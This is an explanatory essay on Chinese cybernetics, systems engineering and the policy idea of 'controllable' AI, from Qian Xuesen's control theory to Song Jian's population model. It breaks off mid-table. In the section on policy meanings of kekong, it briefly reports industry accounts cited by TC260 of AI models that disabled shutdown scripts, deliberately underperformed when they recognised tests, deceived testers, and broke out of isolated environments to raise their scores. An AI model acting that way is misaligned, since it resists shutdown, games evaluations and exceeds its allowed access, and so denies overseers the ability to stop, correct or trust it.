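# Chinese Cybernetics, Systems Engineering and the Idea of Controllable AI

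## What "control" and "controllable" mean in engineering and in Chinese policy

On 19 November 2026 Chinese president Xi Jinping met American president Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to the state news agency Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against the risks of artificial intelligence and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". By then this was a stock phrase. Xi had used it in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and in September a Chinese standards committee copied it into a set of AI guidelines. Chinese officials also say that AI must be "controllable", or *kekong* (可控).

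Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Its Chinese name, *kongzhilun* (控制论), literally means "theory of control". The missile scientist Qian Xuesen founded the Chinese branch of the field in the 1950s, and he and others later applied its methods to administration, population policy and state planning. Chinese leaders who ask for controllable AI may be drawing on this tradition. The lineage explanation is the claim that cybernetics and systems engineering are why China frames the control of AI as it does. But the similar wording may be a coincidence, since "control" is a common word that people in many countries use when they worry about powerful machines. Judging between these views requires knowing the history and, before that, understanding the vocabulary, because "controllable" has an exact meaning in engineering and several looser ones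 in Chinese policy.

### Feedback

Feedback means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct its next action. The usual example is a household thermostat. The owner sets it to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns the heating on when the reading falls a little below 20 and off when it rises a little above. A heater on a timer has no feedback because it runs for a set period whatever the temperature of the room.

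A missile autopilot works on the same principle with less room for error. If the missile is meant to fly due north and a gust pushes its nose two degrees to the east, a gyroscope measures the error and the autopilot deflects the fins to bring the nose back, reducing the deflection as the error shrinks. But if the fins respond too strongly or too late, the missile swings past north, then back past it again, and the swings may grow until the airframe breaks. Much of control engineering is choosing the strength and timing of corrections so that errors die away.

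### The engineers' test of controllability

Feedback is useless if the available inputs cannot affect the thing that needs correcting. Control engineers therefore ask whether a system is controllable, meaning that some available input can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. A "state" here is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes what the system does next. For the simplest large class of systems, the linear ones, engineers write

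x' = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of n state variables, x' is its rate of change and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes if nobody touches it, and B describes where the input enters.

The test is to set the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix and find its rank, which is the number of independent directions among the columns. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. The columns of B are the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, and the system's own motion then carries each push into the directions AB, A²B and onward. Engineers can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, higher powers of A are combinations of lower ones and add no new direction. If the rank is less than n, there is at least one combination of the state variables that no input, however large, can affect.

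A cart on a frictionless track shows this with only two state variables, position p and velocity v. With A = [[0,1],[0,0]], position changes at the rate v, and velocity stays constant unless a force acts on the cart.

If the input is instead a force, it acts on velocity, so B = [0,1] and AB = [1,0]. B and AB point in different directions, so the matrix they form has rank 2 and the cart is controllable. For example, the force can move the cart one metre in two seconds, starting and ending at rest, by accelerating it at one metre per second squared for the first second and braking it equally hard for the next. After one second the cart has covered half a metre and is moving at one metre per second. It covers the other half metre while braking to a stop.

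If the input instead acts only on position, then B = [1,0], AB = [0,0] and the rank is 1. The equations become p' = v + u and v' = 0, which describe a passenger walking along the aisle of a very long train that is coasting. The passenger can reach any position over the ground, and can even stay over one spot by walking backwards at the speed of the train. Walking cannot change the train's speed, however, so v keeps its initial value. A bystander who tracked only the passenger's position would miss this and conclude that the whole system was controllable.

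For every linear system that passes the rank test, there is also a feedback rule that makes errors die away as fast as the engineer likes. For the cart with a force, the rule u = −p, which pushes back in proportion to the distance from zero, makes the cart swing back and forth forever. Adding a term for velocity, u = −p − 2v, brings it to rest at zero without oscillation. On the train, no feedback rule can change v.

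The definition assumes that the engineer knows A and B. It sets no limit on the size of the input u, and it does not specify who supplies u or what they want. A missile can therefore be controllable even if its operator sends it to the wrong city.

### Systems engineering

Systems engineering, the other half of the tradition, means planning and managing a complex undertaking as a whole. In a missile, for example, a heavier guidance set needs a bigger engine, which needs more fuel, which needs a stronger airframe. A team that perfects its own part in isolation may ruin the missile, so somebody has to set the overall design and settle conflicts between the parts. Systems engineering differs in emphasis from feedback because most of the work comes before anything flies. According to Wang Hongzhe's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, Qian's 1954 book *Engineering Cybernetics*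 became one of the most cited theoretical texts on automation. Qian came to apply the term "systems engineering" to any undertaking, including government.

### The Chinese words

In English the words "cybernetics" and "control" look unrelated. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name of the field from the Greek for "steersman". In Chinese the link is easy to see. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, the Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026) report that Xi asked that AI remain under *renlei kongzhi* (人类控制), "human control". The last two characters are the first two of *kongzhilun*, "cybernetics". This is still weak evidence that the phrase comes from cybernetics, because *kongzhi* is the everyday word for control, and Chinese speakers use it of budgets, epidemics and cars. Such resemblances are easy to find. In the same account Xi speaks of steering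 the great ship of China–US relations, which nobody would take as a reference to Wiener's steersman.

Chinese textbooks use two names for the engineering property that the rank test checks, *nengkongxing* (能控性) and *kekongxing* (可控性). *Neng* and *ke* both mean roughly "can", and *xing* forms a noun, as "-ity" does in English. The policy word *kekong* is the second term without its ending, so the overlap is closer than with *kongzhilun*. But *kekong* is also an everyday word, used for example of a fire that the brigade can contain.

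Its opposite is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". In writing on AI safety, it means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Drivers also use the word for a skidding car. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the September guidelines mentioned above, lists *shikong* in the behaviour of AI agents among the prominent risks that call for international consensus. It also uses the word for a single robot that goes wrong in an automated warehouse or on a production line and sets off failures in the machines around it. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

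*Anquan* (安全) causes translators the most trouble because it covers both "safety" and "security". In November Xinhua chose "safety risks". In July *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version of the Shanghai speech, called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and, some paragraphs later, "safe, secure and controllable". The Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), has *anquan kekong* for the shorter phrase and *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong* for the longer one. *Kekao* means "reliable", so the translators either dropped it or turned it into "secure". The title page of TC260's framework uses *anquan* twice, and the English equivalent is "Safety" in the document's name and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's.

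Using one Chinese word for both "safety" and "security" affects more than translation. TC260 lists models that deceive their testers under a heading it translates as "Inherent safety risks of AI", and a few pages later, under the same heading, it lists foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. An English-speaking safety researcher would treat these as separate subjects. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an analysis for the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, argues that the single word blurs the line between the dangers of advanced models, public safety and the security of the regime. That seems right as far as it goes, though the double meaning is not unique to Chinese. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* have it too.

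### Three policy meanings of "controllable"

In policy texts *kekong* can describe a machine, a risk or a supply of technology.

Applied to a machine, *kekong* means that the machine obeys its operator. TC260 explains the worry behind this usage by citing industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script and went on with their task after being ordered to shut down, and of models that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed in it. Others reportedly broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the "operational controllability" of AI and its "interruptibility". China took a similar line on weapons in a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. According to passages reproduced by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, the paper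 proposes to ban "unacceptable" systems and to regulate "acceptable" ones so that they are *anquan*, reliable and *kekong*. Acceptable systems should stay under human control whatever their degree of autonomy and, in the centre's English rendering, "allow human intervention at any time".

When *kekong* describes a risk, it means that the harm stays within limits somebody is prepared to accept. TC260 recommends regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies may try out new technology under supervision, as an arrangement with *kekong* risks. A risk can be controllable in this sense even if the machine is not obedient. For example, a model that ignores half its instructions poses a controllable risk if it runs on an isolated computer and has no access to anything of value.

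When Chinese policy applies "controllable" to technology in general, it means free from foreign control. The word has this meaning in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "indigenous and controllable", and often in *anquan kekong*, which appeared in Chinese rules for information technology before anyone applied it to AI. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), a reference work from Stanford University, explains that both phrases describe systems that behave as expected and without outside interference. A ministry that replaces an American operating system with a Chinese one gains controllability in this sense, even if the new system crashes more often, because no foreign supplier can withhold updates or leave a backdoor.

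A system can be controllable in one sense and not in another. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips is free of foreign control even if it disables its own shutdown script. An American model that a Chinese firm rents over the internet may follow every instruction until its owner cuts off the service. Context usually shows which meaning a speaker intends. When Xi asked for *anquan kekong* AI in July, his next sentences dealt with risks, misuse and human control, so the supply of technology was probably not his main concern, even though the phrase had long been used in that field. Some sentences combine two meanings. In Tsinghua CISS's English version, the 2025 TC260 framework promises in a single sentence to prevent "uncontrolled risks" to the survival of humanity and to keep AI under human control.

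*Kekong* also doesn't specify who is in control. China's central bank describes its digital currency as offering "controllable anonymity". Small payments are anonymous and large ones traceable, and a wallet opened with only a phone number can spend at most 2,000 yuan per transaction. DigiChina notes that a central authority has this control, not the wallet holder. Lee similarly asks which humans would be in control under Xi's formula that AI must stay under human control.

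None of the three meanings includes the rank test. Applying the test requires specifying the state variables, the inputs and the equations that connect them, which officials who ask for controllable AI do not do. The demand that machines obey comes closest, but it still fits the mathematics badly. The test takes as given the matrix B, which describes how inputs enter the system. A model that rewrites its shutdown script changes how the operator's input enters the system, so an engineer who had already found the system controllable would have to test it again.

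Xi wants technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and TC260 wants regulators to sense changes as they happen and respond quickly. Both describe a feedback loop in outline, in which one measures, compares and corrects. An advocate of the lineage explanation could argue that this general scheme is the resemblance that matters, since a speech would not include the mathematics. But fire services and central banks also work this way, and neither needed Qian's ideas to do so. The scheme also leaves out the question that the engineers' definition of controllability is meant to answer, which is whether the available corrections can affect the part of the system that has gone wrong.

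The language of control engineering can also be applied to AI without a Chinese tradition, as two international standards bodies did in ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Its scope includes "state transition" and "state observability", which control engineers use to mean that a system's state can be worked out from its outputs. It also includes the process and cost of transferring control, a practical matter that the rank test does not address. This wording is closer to the engineers' vocabulary than anything in Xi's speeches. A shared word is therefore not proof of a shared idea, and the lineage explanation needs other evidence, such as officials who trained in the tradition, drafters who cite it, or methods that passed from missile design into AI regulation.

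## Cybernetics arrives in China, 1935 to 1976

Norbert Wiener taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing during the academic year that began in September 1935, thirteen years before he published *Cybernetics*. Lee Yuk-wing, an electrical engineer, and the mathematician Hiong King-lai had invited him. According to Wang, Wiener lectured on Fourier integrals and series, and he and Lee made a first attempt at an "analogy-computing machine". Cybernetics did not yet exist as a subject, and the visit mattered mainly because of the people Wiener met, above all the mathematician Hua Luogeng, who attended the lectures and two decades later led campaigns to bring applied mathematics into Chinese farms and factories. Also in 1935, Qian Xuesen left China to study at MIT, Wiener's own university.

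### A hostile dictionary and a new name

Soviet writers at first dismissed cybernetics as bourgeois pseudoscience, and accounts differ on whether China joined in. In *Trust is good, control is better*, a doctoral thesis on China's social credit system, Knight (2025) writes that China followed Moscow's lead and took no official interest in the field in the earliest years of the People's Republic. Attitudes changed when Soviet scholars re-examined the subject after Stalin's death.

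The other account is that China never had a hostile phase of its own, because cybernetics arrived just as Soviet opinion of it was changing. The chronology in Zhang's *Integrating Humans with Machines*, a study of Chinese science fiction that draws on the historian Peng Yongdong, fits this account better. In 1953 a Chinese journal of translations listed cybernetics in a catalogue as "mechanism theory", without explaining it. In 1955 a Soviet philosophical dictionary appeared in Chinese with a disapproving entry on *danao jixielun* (大脑机械论), "brain mechanism theory". The same year, Chinese journals began to translate Soviet articles introducing the field, some of them favourable. Chinese readers therefore encountered the Soviet hostility and its retraction in translation at about the same time. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since officials could lack interest in cybernetics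 without campaigning against it.

The dictionary's one lasting effect was on the field's Chinese name. When the editors of the translation journal wanted to publish a favourable Soviet article, they needed a name without the bad associations, so they consulted Gong Yuzhi, an official in the science division of the Party's propaganda department. They settled on *kongzhilun*, "theory of control". Wiener's subtitle was "control and communication in the animal and the machine", but the Chinese name mentioned only control. By 1963 a Chinese journal article defined the whole field as a theoretical summary of automatic control technology. The likeness between *kongzhilun* and today's talk of "human control" is therefore partly due to the editors' wish to avoid the question of whether brains are machines.

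### Qian's detention

Meanwhile, Qian had become one of the American military's most trusted scientists. He worked under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and sat on the Air Force's scientific advisory board. In the summer of 1950, the FBI questioned him about communist connections. According to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics*, he resigned and prepared to leave for China, and the immigration service then detained him on informants' testimony that he had joined the American Communist Party in 1938. The FBI had found little else against him. Officials wanted to hold him until his knowledge of missiles was out of date.

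He spent five years in this limbo, partly under house arrest but still allowed to teach. In autumn 1955 the United States let him leave, reportedly in exchange for eleven American pilots captured in the Korean War. By then he had published the book that established his reputation in the field. According to a January 1955 Caltech notice, he had developed it for a course on the theory of stability and control.

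### *Engineering Cybernetics*

In the preface to *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), published under the spelling Hsue-shen Tsien, Qian narrows Wiener's cybernetics to the parts with direct engineering applications "in designing controlled or guided systems". He recalls that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère coined the word *cybernétique* for a science of civil government, and remarks that this grandiose scheme "has not, and perhaps never will, come to fruition". Twenty-five years later Qian was promoting such a science himself, and later writers tend to interpret the book in light of his whole career. Knight credits him with broadening Wiener's comparatively narrow field into a holistic "systems engineering" that absorbed control theory, and Palladium says much the same. Wang dates Qian's interest in social applications to the late 1940s, but if that is right, Qian kept it out of the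 book.

Qian wanted to write more than a manual. He distinguishes an engineering science, which organises the principles behind many devices, from the practice of building any one of them, and tells the reader that "no gadget is mentioned". He compares his subject to fluid mechanics, which both aircraft designers and meteorologists use.

The book's first fourteen chapters deal with systems whose behaviour the designer already knows. The contents list in Purple Culture's *Engineering Cybernetics*, a bookseller's listing, includes delayed combustion in rocket motors, turbojet control and when to cut off a rocket's engine. Chapter 15 drops the assumption that the system's behaviour is known. The control engineer Gao (2016), in *Erratum to: Engineering cybernetics*, quotes the passage in which Qian points out that the properties of the system "were always assumed to be known", and calls it the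 book's turning point. Qian argues that in reality those properties may vary widely and unpredictably. For example, ice on an aircraft changes how it flies, so the designer's equations no longer describe it accurately.

Qian's remedy is to have the controller keep measuring during operation and search for the best setting. Y. T. Li had already described this technique in 1951 and applied it to an internal combustion engine. In the version called peak-holding, the controller moves an input, such as the ignition timing, steadily in one direction and records the highest output so far. Output rises, passes its peak and begins to fall. When it has fallen by a set amount, the controller reverses the direction of the input, which crosses the peak again from the other side. The input keeps swinging around the best setting for as long as the engine runs, and follows that setting if it changes.

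The price is easy to calculate if the machinery responds at once. Near the peak, output is roughly

y = m − kx²

where m is the highest possible output, x is the distance of the input from its best setting, and k says how sharply output falls away. If the input swings at constant speed between −a and a, the controller reverses it when output has dropped by c = ka². The average of x² over the swing is a²/3, so the average loss is c/3. A controller that waits for a drop of 3 per cent gives up 1 per cent of the engine's output on average. A smaller c would cost less, but random noise in the measurements might then trigger a reversal in the wrong place.

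Real engines and instruments also respond late, so the input has overshot by the time the drop shows on the gauge. Qian returned to this problem in *Analysis of peak-holding optimalizing control* (Tsien and Serdengecti, 1955), which provided charts for reading off the required input speed and the resulting loss for given delays.

Peak-holding needs no equation for the engine, but it assumes that there is only one peak, since the controller may otherwise settle on a lower one. It also assumes that trying settings on both sides of the peak is safe, that the gauge is accurate, and that somebody has chosen the right quantity to maximise.

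Zhiqiang Gao presents this part of Qian's thought as a guide for the present in a talk abstract on *Prof. Zhiqiang Gao*, a web page of the Mexican university Ibero. He argues that model-based control theory hardly scales to the complexity of neural networks, and that engineers should return to Qian's idea that a controller cannot rely only on what its designer knew beforehand. Gao has spent three decades developing a control method for systems with unknown dynamics, so he has a reason to see Qian as a forerunner. Still, this chapter of the book comes closest to the difficulty AI poses, which is that nobody can write down the system's equations in a useful form.

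The last chapter, "Control of Error", turns from unknown systems to unreliable parts. It begins with duplication. If three copies of a component each fail with probability p, independently of one another, a machine that follows the majority output errs with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three times in ten thousand when p is 1 per cent. But the device that counts the votes can fail too, so the chapter introduces multiplexing, a method that the mathematician John von Neumann had presented in lectures at Caltech in 1952. Each wire is replaced by a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and after each operation another stage brings a bundle that is mostly right closer to complete agreement. If the single parts are good enough, the designer can make the whole as reliable as desired by adding wires to the bundles. The method works only if failures are independent, so it would not protect against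 a design mistake shared by three autopilots.

The book does not contain the formal definition of controllability, which Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, introduced only around 1960. Qian's early chapters mostly describe a system by how its output responds to its input, which can miss a variable that no input affects, such as the speed of the coasting train in the earlier example. A Chinese article, *Qian Xuesen and Engineering Cybernetics* (2001), accordingly gives the book a role in the transition from "classical" to "modern" control theory.

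Qian later prepared a revised edition with his protégé Song Jian, a missile guidance specialist who went on to build a mathematical model of China's population. According to Palladium, it covered developments since 1954 in control theory, information theory, systems theory, operations research and management science. Kalman's work falls within that period. Operations research and management science have little to do with guiding a missile, and their inclusion reflects Qian's work since his return to China.

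### Planning and operations research

On the ship home in 1955, Qian discussed operations research with Xu Guozhi, another returning scientist. Operations research uses mathematics to choose among ways of running an operation, and the American military had used it for logistics during the war. Qian thought a socialist country could use it far more widely because it planned its economy. In 1956 he and Xu set up China's first operations research group at the Institute of Mechanics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with control theory as one of its four main areas.

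The government was then drawing up its 1956 to 1967 plan for science and technology. Knight reports that Qian is said to have been directly involved in adding computers, semiconductors, automation, wireless control, ballistic missiles and atomic energy to it, which went well beyond what his Chinese and Soviet colleagues had suggested. The plan opened the way for large-scale Soviet technical aid. The historian Wang Zuoyue, whom Knight follows, sees it as a compromise between factions whose quarrels soon resumed, though Chinese scholars often portray it as the work of a united and far-sighted leadership. Qian's recorded contribution, a list of technologies to develop, matters for the lineage explanation because it put cyberneticians close to state planners early on without making the plan itself cybernetic.

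Hua Luogeng took mathematics further into everyday administration. In 1958 he led a campaign in which the authorities sent engineers around the country to apply operations research to farming, along with people Knight takes to be ideological chaperones. Hua had turned to applied work after political attacks on pure mathematics. One of his main tools was linear programming, a way of finding the cheapest plan when costs and limits are all simple sums.

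Suppose depot A holds 30 tonnes of grain and depot B holds 20, and two mills need 25 tonnes each. A is 10 kilometres from the first mill and 30 from the second. B is 20 kilometres from the first and 15 from the second. If A sends x tonnes to the first mill, the totals fix the other three loads, and the haulage comes to 1,325 − 25x tonne-kilometres. No load can be negative, so x must lie between 5 and 25. Haulage is lowest, at 700 tonne-kilometres, when x is 25, and highest, at 1,200, when x is 5. With hundreds of depots, nobody could find the best plan by eye, and it could save a lot of haulage.

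The method works only if depot A really holds 30 tonnes. The Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962 was Mao's drive for rapid industrialisation and collective farming. During it, officials dismantled much of the statistical system and reported record harvests that did not exist, while tens of millions of people starved. Even with good mathematics, planners could not use such figures to correct errors.

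In 1958 Qian published an article on what farming might achieve within ten years, including weather modification and algae as food, with a diagram of agriculture as one connected system fed by sunlight. Newspapers excerpted a line saying that yields had not reached their "ideal" peak and used it to press officials for more. Palladium calls the excerpt misleading and adds that Qian, in Beijing, lacked full information. That reading is charitable, because the rest of Qian's article suited the mood of 1958 quite well. When the Leap collapsed, the operations researchers went back to the defence industry.

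In 1962 Qian recruited Song Jian, who had just returned from studying cybernetics in the Soviet Union, and the mathematician Guan Zhaozhi to set up China's first cybernetics laboratory. Under its "3-3 system", a third of the scholars came from the sciences, a third from engineering and a third from the social sciences. This mix was unusual at a time when the Party considered social science unnecessary, believing that Marxism already explained society. Wang considers Qian's ideas on quantifying society at least as advanced as American and Soviet ones. But Palladium judges that large state projects in cybernetics were impossible before 1978, because China lacked computers and stability and the field's association with the Soviet Union had become politically dangerous.

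### The overall design department

A way of organising work did take hold, and it developed in the missile programme. Qian headed the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of National Defence, which developed the missiles. Its overall design department (*zongti shejibu*, 总体设计部) was a body of experts responsible for the missile as a whole, and it generally built no components itself.

The department began with what the military wanted, such as a missile that could carry a given warhead 1,000 kilometres. Its staff worked out several complete designs on paper, compared them and chose one. They divided this design into requirements for each team, such as a maximum weight for the guidance set and a minimum thrust for the engine. When a team could not meet its requirement, the department recalculated the whole design before deciding which team should compromise.

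Suppose the guidance team asks for an extra 50 kilograms. The speed a rocket can gain, leaving out gravity and air resistance, is

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁)

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass when the fuel is gone. For a missile of 30 tonnes at launch and 5 at burnout, with an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second, the extra weight costs about 19 metres per second. On a range of 1,000 kilometres, that is a loss of roughly 12 kilometres. The department can accept the shorter range, make the airframe team save 50 kilograms, or refuse. The guidance team knows how much accuracy the weight would buy, and the airframe team knows how hard the saving would be, but neither is in a position to weigh one against the other.

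The first launch of the DF-2 showed what could go wrong between teams. The DF-2 was the first missile that Chinese engineers designed largely by themselves, after the Soviet advisers left. On 21 March 1962 it went out of control soon after lift-off and crashed close to the pad. Accounts of the programme usually give two causes: the engine was structurally too weak, and the designers had treated the body of the missile as rigid when it bent.

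Bending is dangerous because a gyroscope fixed at one point of the missile's body registers it as turning, so the autopilot steers against it too. The missile as a whole turns slowly, so a slight delay in the steering does little harm. But if the body flexes four times a second, a delay of a sixteenth of a second is a quarter of a cycle, and the steering pushes the body in the direction it is already moving, making the bending worse with each push. Tests of the airframe alone might reveal no fault, and the autopilot would be stable when tested on a rigid model.

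After the crash, the academy gave the department more authority and required far more ground testing, from single components up to the complete missile. A redesigned DF-2 flew successfully in June 1964. According to Palladium, a DF-2 carried a live nuclear warhead from Inner Mongolia to a test site in Xinjiang in 1966.

This success gave Qian's methods more prestige than any theoretical book could have. The US Air Force had made a similar arrangement in 1954, when it hired the Ramo-Wooldridge company to work on its Atlas missile. The arrangement suited missiles especially well because everyone involved agreed on their purpose and the department could test its decisions by firing one.

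### Cybernetics under Mao

Mao Zedong valued the missiles but rejected the use of cybernetics to govern society. According to Zhang, he annotated a report on Soviet debates about cybernetics in December 1963, calling its application to the problems of human society "a metaphysical theory of subjective idealism". Zhang suggests that Mao objected because he believed societies change through forces inside them. His rejection complicates any history that traces cybernetic government in China back to the 1950s.

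He also denied that machines could think. The argument came from Marxism, which holds that human thought develops out of labour and social relations. The Peking University mathematician Wu Yunzeng argued in the *People's Daily* in 1965 that a computer's operations differ in kind from thought because computers do not labour or have social relations. The same view appeared in children's fiction. In a 1963 story about a robot dog that learns from experience, a scientist tells his nephew that "machines are still machines".

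During the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that began in 1966, people used this doctrine to condemn fiction and research about intelligent machines. Editors at a popular science magazine denounced their own decision to print a Soviet story about a robot that becomes conscious and tries to dissect its maker, calling the suggestion that "humans will be dominated by machines" reactionary and unscientific. In 1972 Jiang Xinsong and two fellow automation engineers petitioned the Academy of Sciences to invest in artificial intelligence and robots. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Robotics Dream Began in 1972*, officials in industry did not take robots seriously, and radicals then condemned the field as "idealist pseudoscience". One radical magazine argued that people could not manufacture intelligence, because if they could, something more intelligent than humans would be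 bound to appear.

Chinese officials now warn that AI may escape human control, a possibility that magazine dismissed as absurd, so their warnings can hardly come from the official doctrine of the Mao years. The belief that machines are tools and people are their masters is closer to the demand for human control. But it rested on a theory of labour, and Zhang finds little sign that its defenders feared what machines might do.

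The radical leaders later known as the Gang of Four attacked cybernetics by name in the early 1970s, along with genetics and relativity. Weapons scientists were safer than most. The premier, Zhou Enlai, personally protected about a hundred scientists, including Qian, who could stay at home when factions began fighting at the ministry that built the missiles. Qian published almost nothing between a 1965 article on space exploration and a formulaic tribute to Mao in September 1976. Hua Luogeng was protected by a letter of commendation from Mao. Because protection depended on military usefulness, the cyberneticians who kept their standing were mostly missile engineers, and the next leadership turned to them for expertise.

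Outside the ministries, electronics had boomed. Chen Boda, one of Mao's closest aides, had argued that the industry should lead the whole economy and that small workshops could take part. By Wang's figures, local electronics firms produced 825 million yuan of goods in 1968, about 63 per cent of the total, against 494 million from centrally run enterprises. In 1970 China had two and a half times as many electronics factories as a year earlier. The campaign to build them reached even Tibet and Qinghai, which had no experience in the industry. Part of its purpose was military, since scattered factories could keep working if the Soviet Union occupied the north. Mao had complained in 1956 that the Soviet Union concentrated everything in the hands of the central authorities. The campaign instead spread production across many local factories, an approach close to the reverse of an overall design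 department.

Wang calls the campaign a "Cyber Great Leap Forward". That is a strong claim, because the figures cover only yuan and factories, and a neighbourhood workshop could assemble radio parts without any theory of feedback. Wang's case is stronger on what people then expected of machines. Chinese writing on computers from the 1950s to the 1970s presented automation as a way to help create "new people" (*xinren*, 新人), not as a way to do without workers. These people would learn to build and run the machines, then change society and its technology in turn. Women in neighbourhood factories and textile mills made components and even whole computers. When American computer specialists toured China in the early 1970s, their hosts took them to the Yangtze River Radio Factory, which built computers and had previously made door handles.

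## Systems engineering applied to society, 1978 to 1989

Mao died in September 1976, and within two years the new leadership was asking missile scientists to help with the civilian economy. In March 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, told a National Science Conference that science was a productive force and that scientists belonged to the working class. Knight reports that the plan adopted there mentioned cybernetics among its 108 research projects and emphasised computer-based prediction in economic planning. According to Palladium, the government was also cutting the defence budget sharply, and the missile scientists needed new work to show that they were still useful.

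### From the missile to the whole country

On 27 September 1978 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* published "The technology of organisation and management: systems engineering", an article by Qian, his old colleague Xu Guozhi and his secretary Wang Shouyun. It starts from the work of the overall design department in the missile programme. It defines a system as a whole with a particular function, made up of parts that interact and depend on one another, and itself part of a larger system. The definition sets no upper limit on a system's size, so it covers a guidance set, the missile that contains it, the weapons programme that includes the missile, and the economy that includes the programme.

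In their account, a factory manager has six things to manage: people, materials, equipment, money, tasks and information. Information is on the list because the other five affect one another. If a cotton shipment will reach a mill a week late, the manager can overhaul the looms that week, let workers take leave and postpone a loan, but only if somebody reports the delay in time.

*钱学森系统工程思想的历史启迪和现实意义* (Song Yurong and Lü Chengdong, 2024), an article on Qian's legacy, treats his 1954 book as the foundation of the 1978 article. The two are connected, but loosely, since the 1978 article owes more to operations research and the management of the missile programme than to the book's mathematics of feedback.

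Early in 1979, Qian and the economist Wu Jiapei extended the argument to society as a whole. In the journal *Economic Management*, they proposed a "social engineering" (*shehui gongcheng*, 社会工程) and called society a "giant system", broader in range and more complex than anything systems engineers had handled before.

Wu worked on input–output analysis, which gives an idea of what such engineering might involve. It calculates how much each industry must produce when industries use one another's products. Suppose builders need 100 tonnes of steel, making each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining each tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. Steel output s must then equal 100 + 0.1c, and coal output c must equal 0.5s, which gives about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal. If a planner ordered exactly 100 tonnes of steel, the builders would not get enough. With hundreds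 of industries, the planner needs a computer, and every industry must report its figures honestly.

Reform was meanwhile taking a different approach. In December 1980 Chen Yun, the Party's senior economic planner, advised "crossing the river by touching the stones", meaning that officials should try a change and see what happened before deciding on the next step. Qian objected, citing his own field, that engineers cannot put a satellite into orbit this way because they have to work out the whole flight before the launch.

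The satellite example suits cases where partial success is worthless. A satellite in low orbit needs a speed of nearly 8 kilometres per second, and one that reaches only 7 falls back to Earth. But Qian's engineers had learned a great deal from the missile that crashed in 1962. In his 1954 book, Qian also recommended a peak-holding controller for systems whose behaviour the designer does not know, and it works much as Chen proposed. The satellite argument depends on planners understanding how a society behaves about as well as engineers understand gravity.

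Qian's 1978 article concluded that putting systems engineering into practice would require "incredibly powerful computers". China had only a handful, among them ageing Soviet mainframes, IBM machines that the central bank had acquired illegally and others that came through European middlemen. The ministry that built China's missiles had both computers and people who knew how to use them, including Song Jian.

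### Song Jian's population equation

In 1978 Song went to Helsinki for the congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, the first a Chinese delegation had attended since 1964. There he met Huibert Kwakernaak, a Dutch control theorist who had published a paper on applying control theory to population policy. Kwakernaak drew on the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study that forecast economic collapse from overpopulation, pollution and resource exhaustion. Song later recalled that he was "extremely excited". Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* describes a similar paper from the Netherlands, co-written by the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder in the early 1970s, in which planners choose a birth rate to "steer" a population from one age profile to another as quickly as possible.

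Back in Beijing he formed a small team with his colleague Yu Jingyuan and the computer specialist Li Guangyuan. Their model keeps count of the people of each age. If P(x,t) is the number aged x at time t, and m(x) is the death rate at that age, then

∂P/∂t + ∂P/∂x = −m(x)P

The left side follows a group of people as they grow older, and the right side removes those who die. New people enter only at age zero:

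P(0,t) = b(t) f ∫ h(x)P(x,t) dx

Here f is the female share of each generation, about 0.487, so fP is the number of women of each age. The function h(x) describes how births are spread over the mother's age. The total fertility rate, b(t), is the number of children an average woman would have in her lifetime at current rates. Demographers had long used equations like these. Song's team took from control engineering the idea of treating b(t) as the input, like the angle of the fins in a missile.

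Each generation exactly replaces itself at one value of b. If every girl survived to motherhood, this value would be 1/0.487, or about 2.05. The team calculated 2.19 for China in 1978, which implies that about 94 in 100 girls survived to motherhood. The team then held b constant and ran the model forward from a 1980 population of 980 million.

| Children per woman | Projected population |
| --- | --- |
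| 3.0 (the rate in 1975) | 4.26 billion in 2080 |
| 2.3 (the team's figure for 1978) | 2.12 billion in 2080 |
| 2.0 | peak of 1.53 billion around 2050 |
| 1.5 | peak of 1.17 billion around 2030 |
| 1.0 | peak of 1.05 billion around 2000 |

Even if women had only one child each from 1980, the population would go on growing for some twenty years. An example with three age groups shows why. Take a country with 500 million people aged 0 to 24, 300 million aged 25 to 49 and 150 million aged 50 to 74. Everybody lives to 75, and half of them are women. In each step of 25 years the young become parents, the parents become old and the old die. The number of new children is b/2 times the number of young people who have become parents. The totals, in millions, are:

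| Children per woman | Start | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
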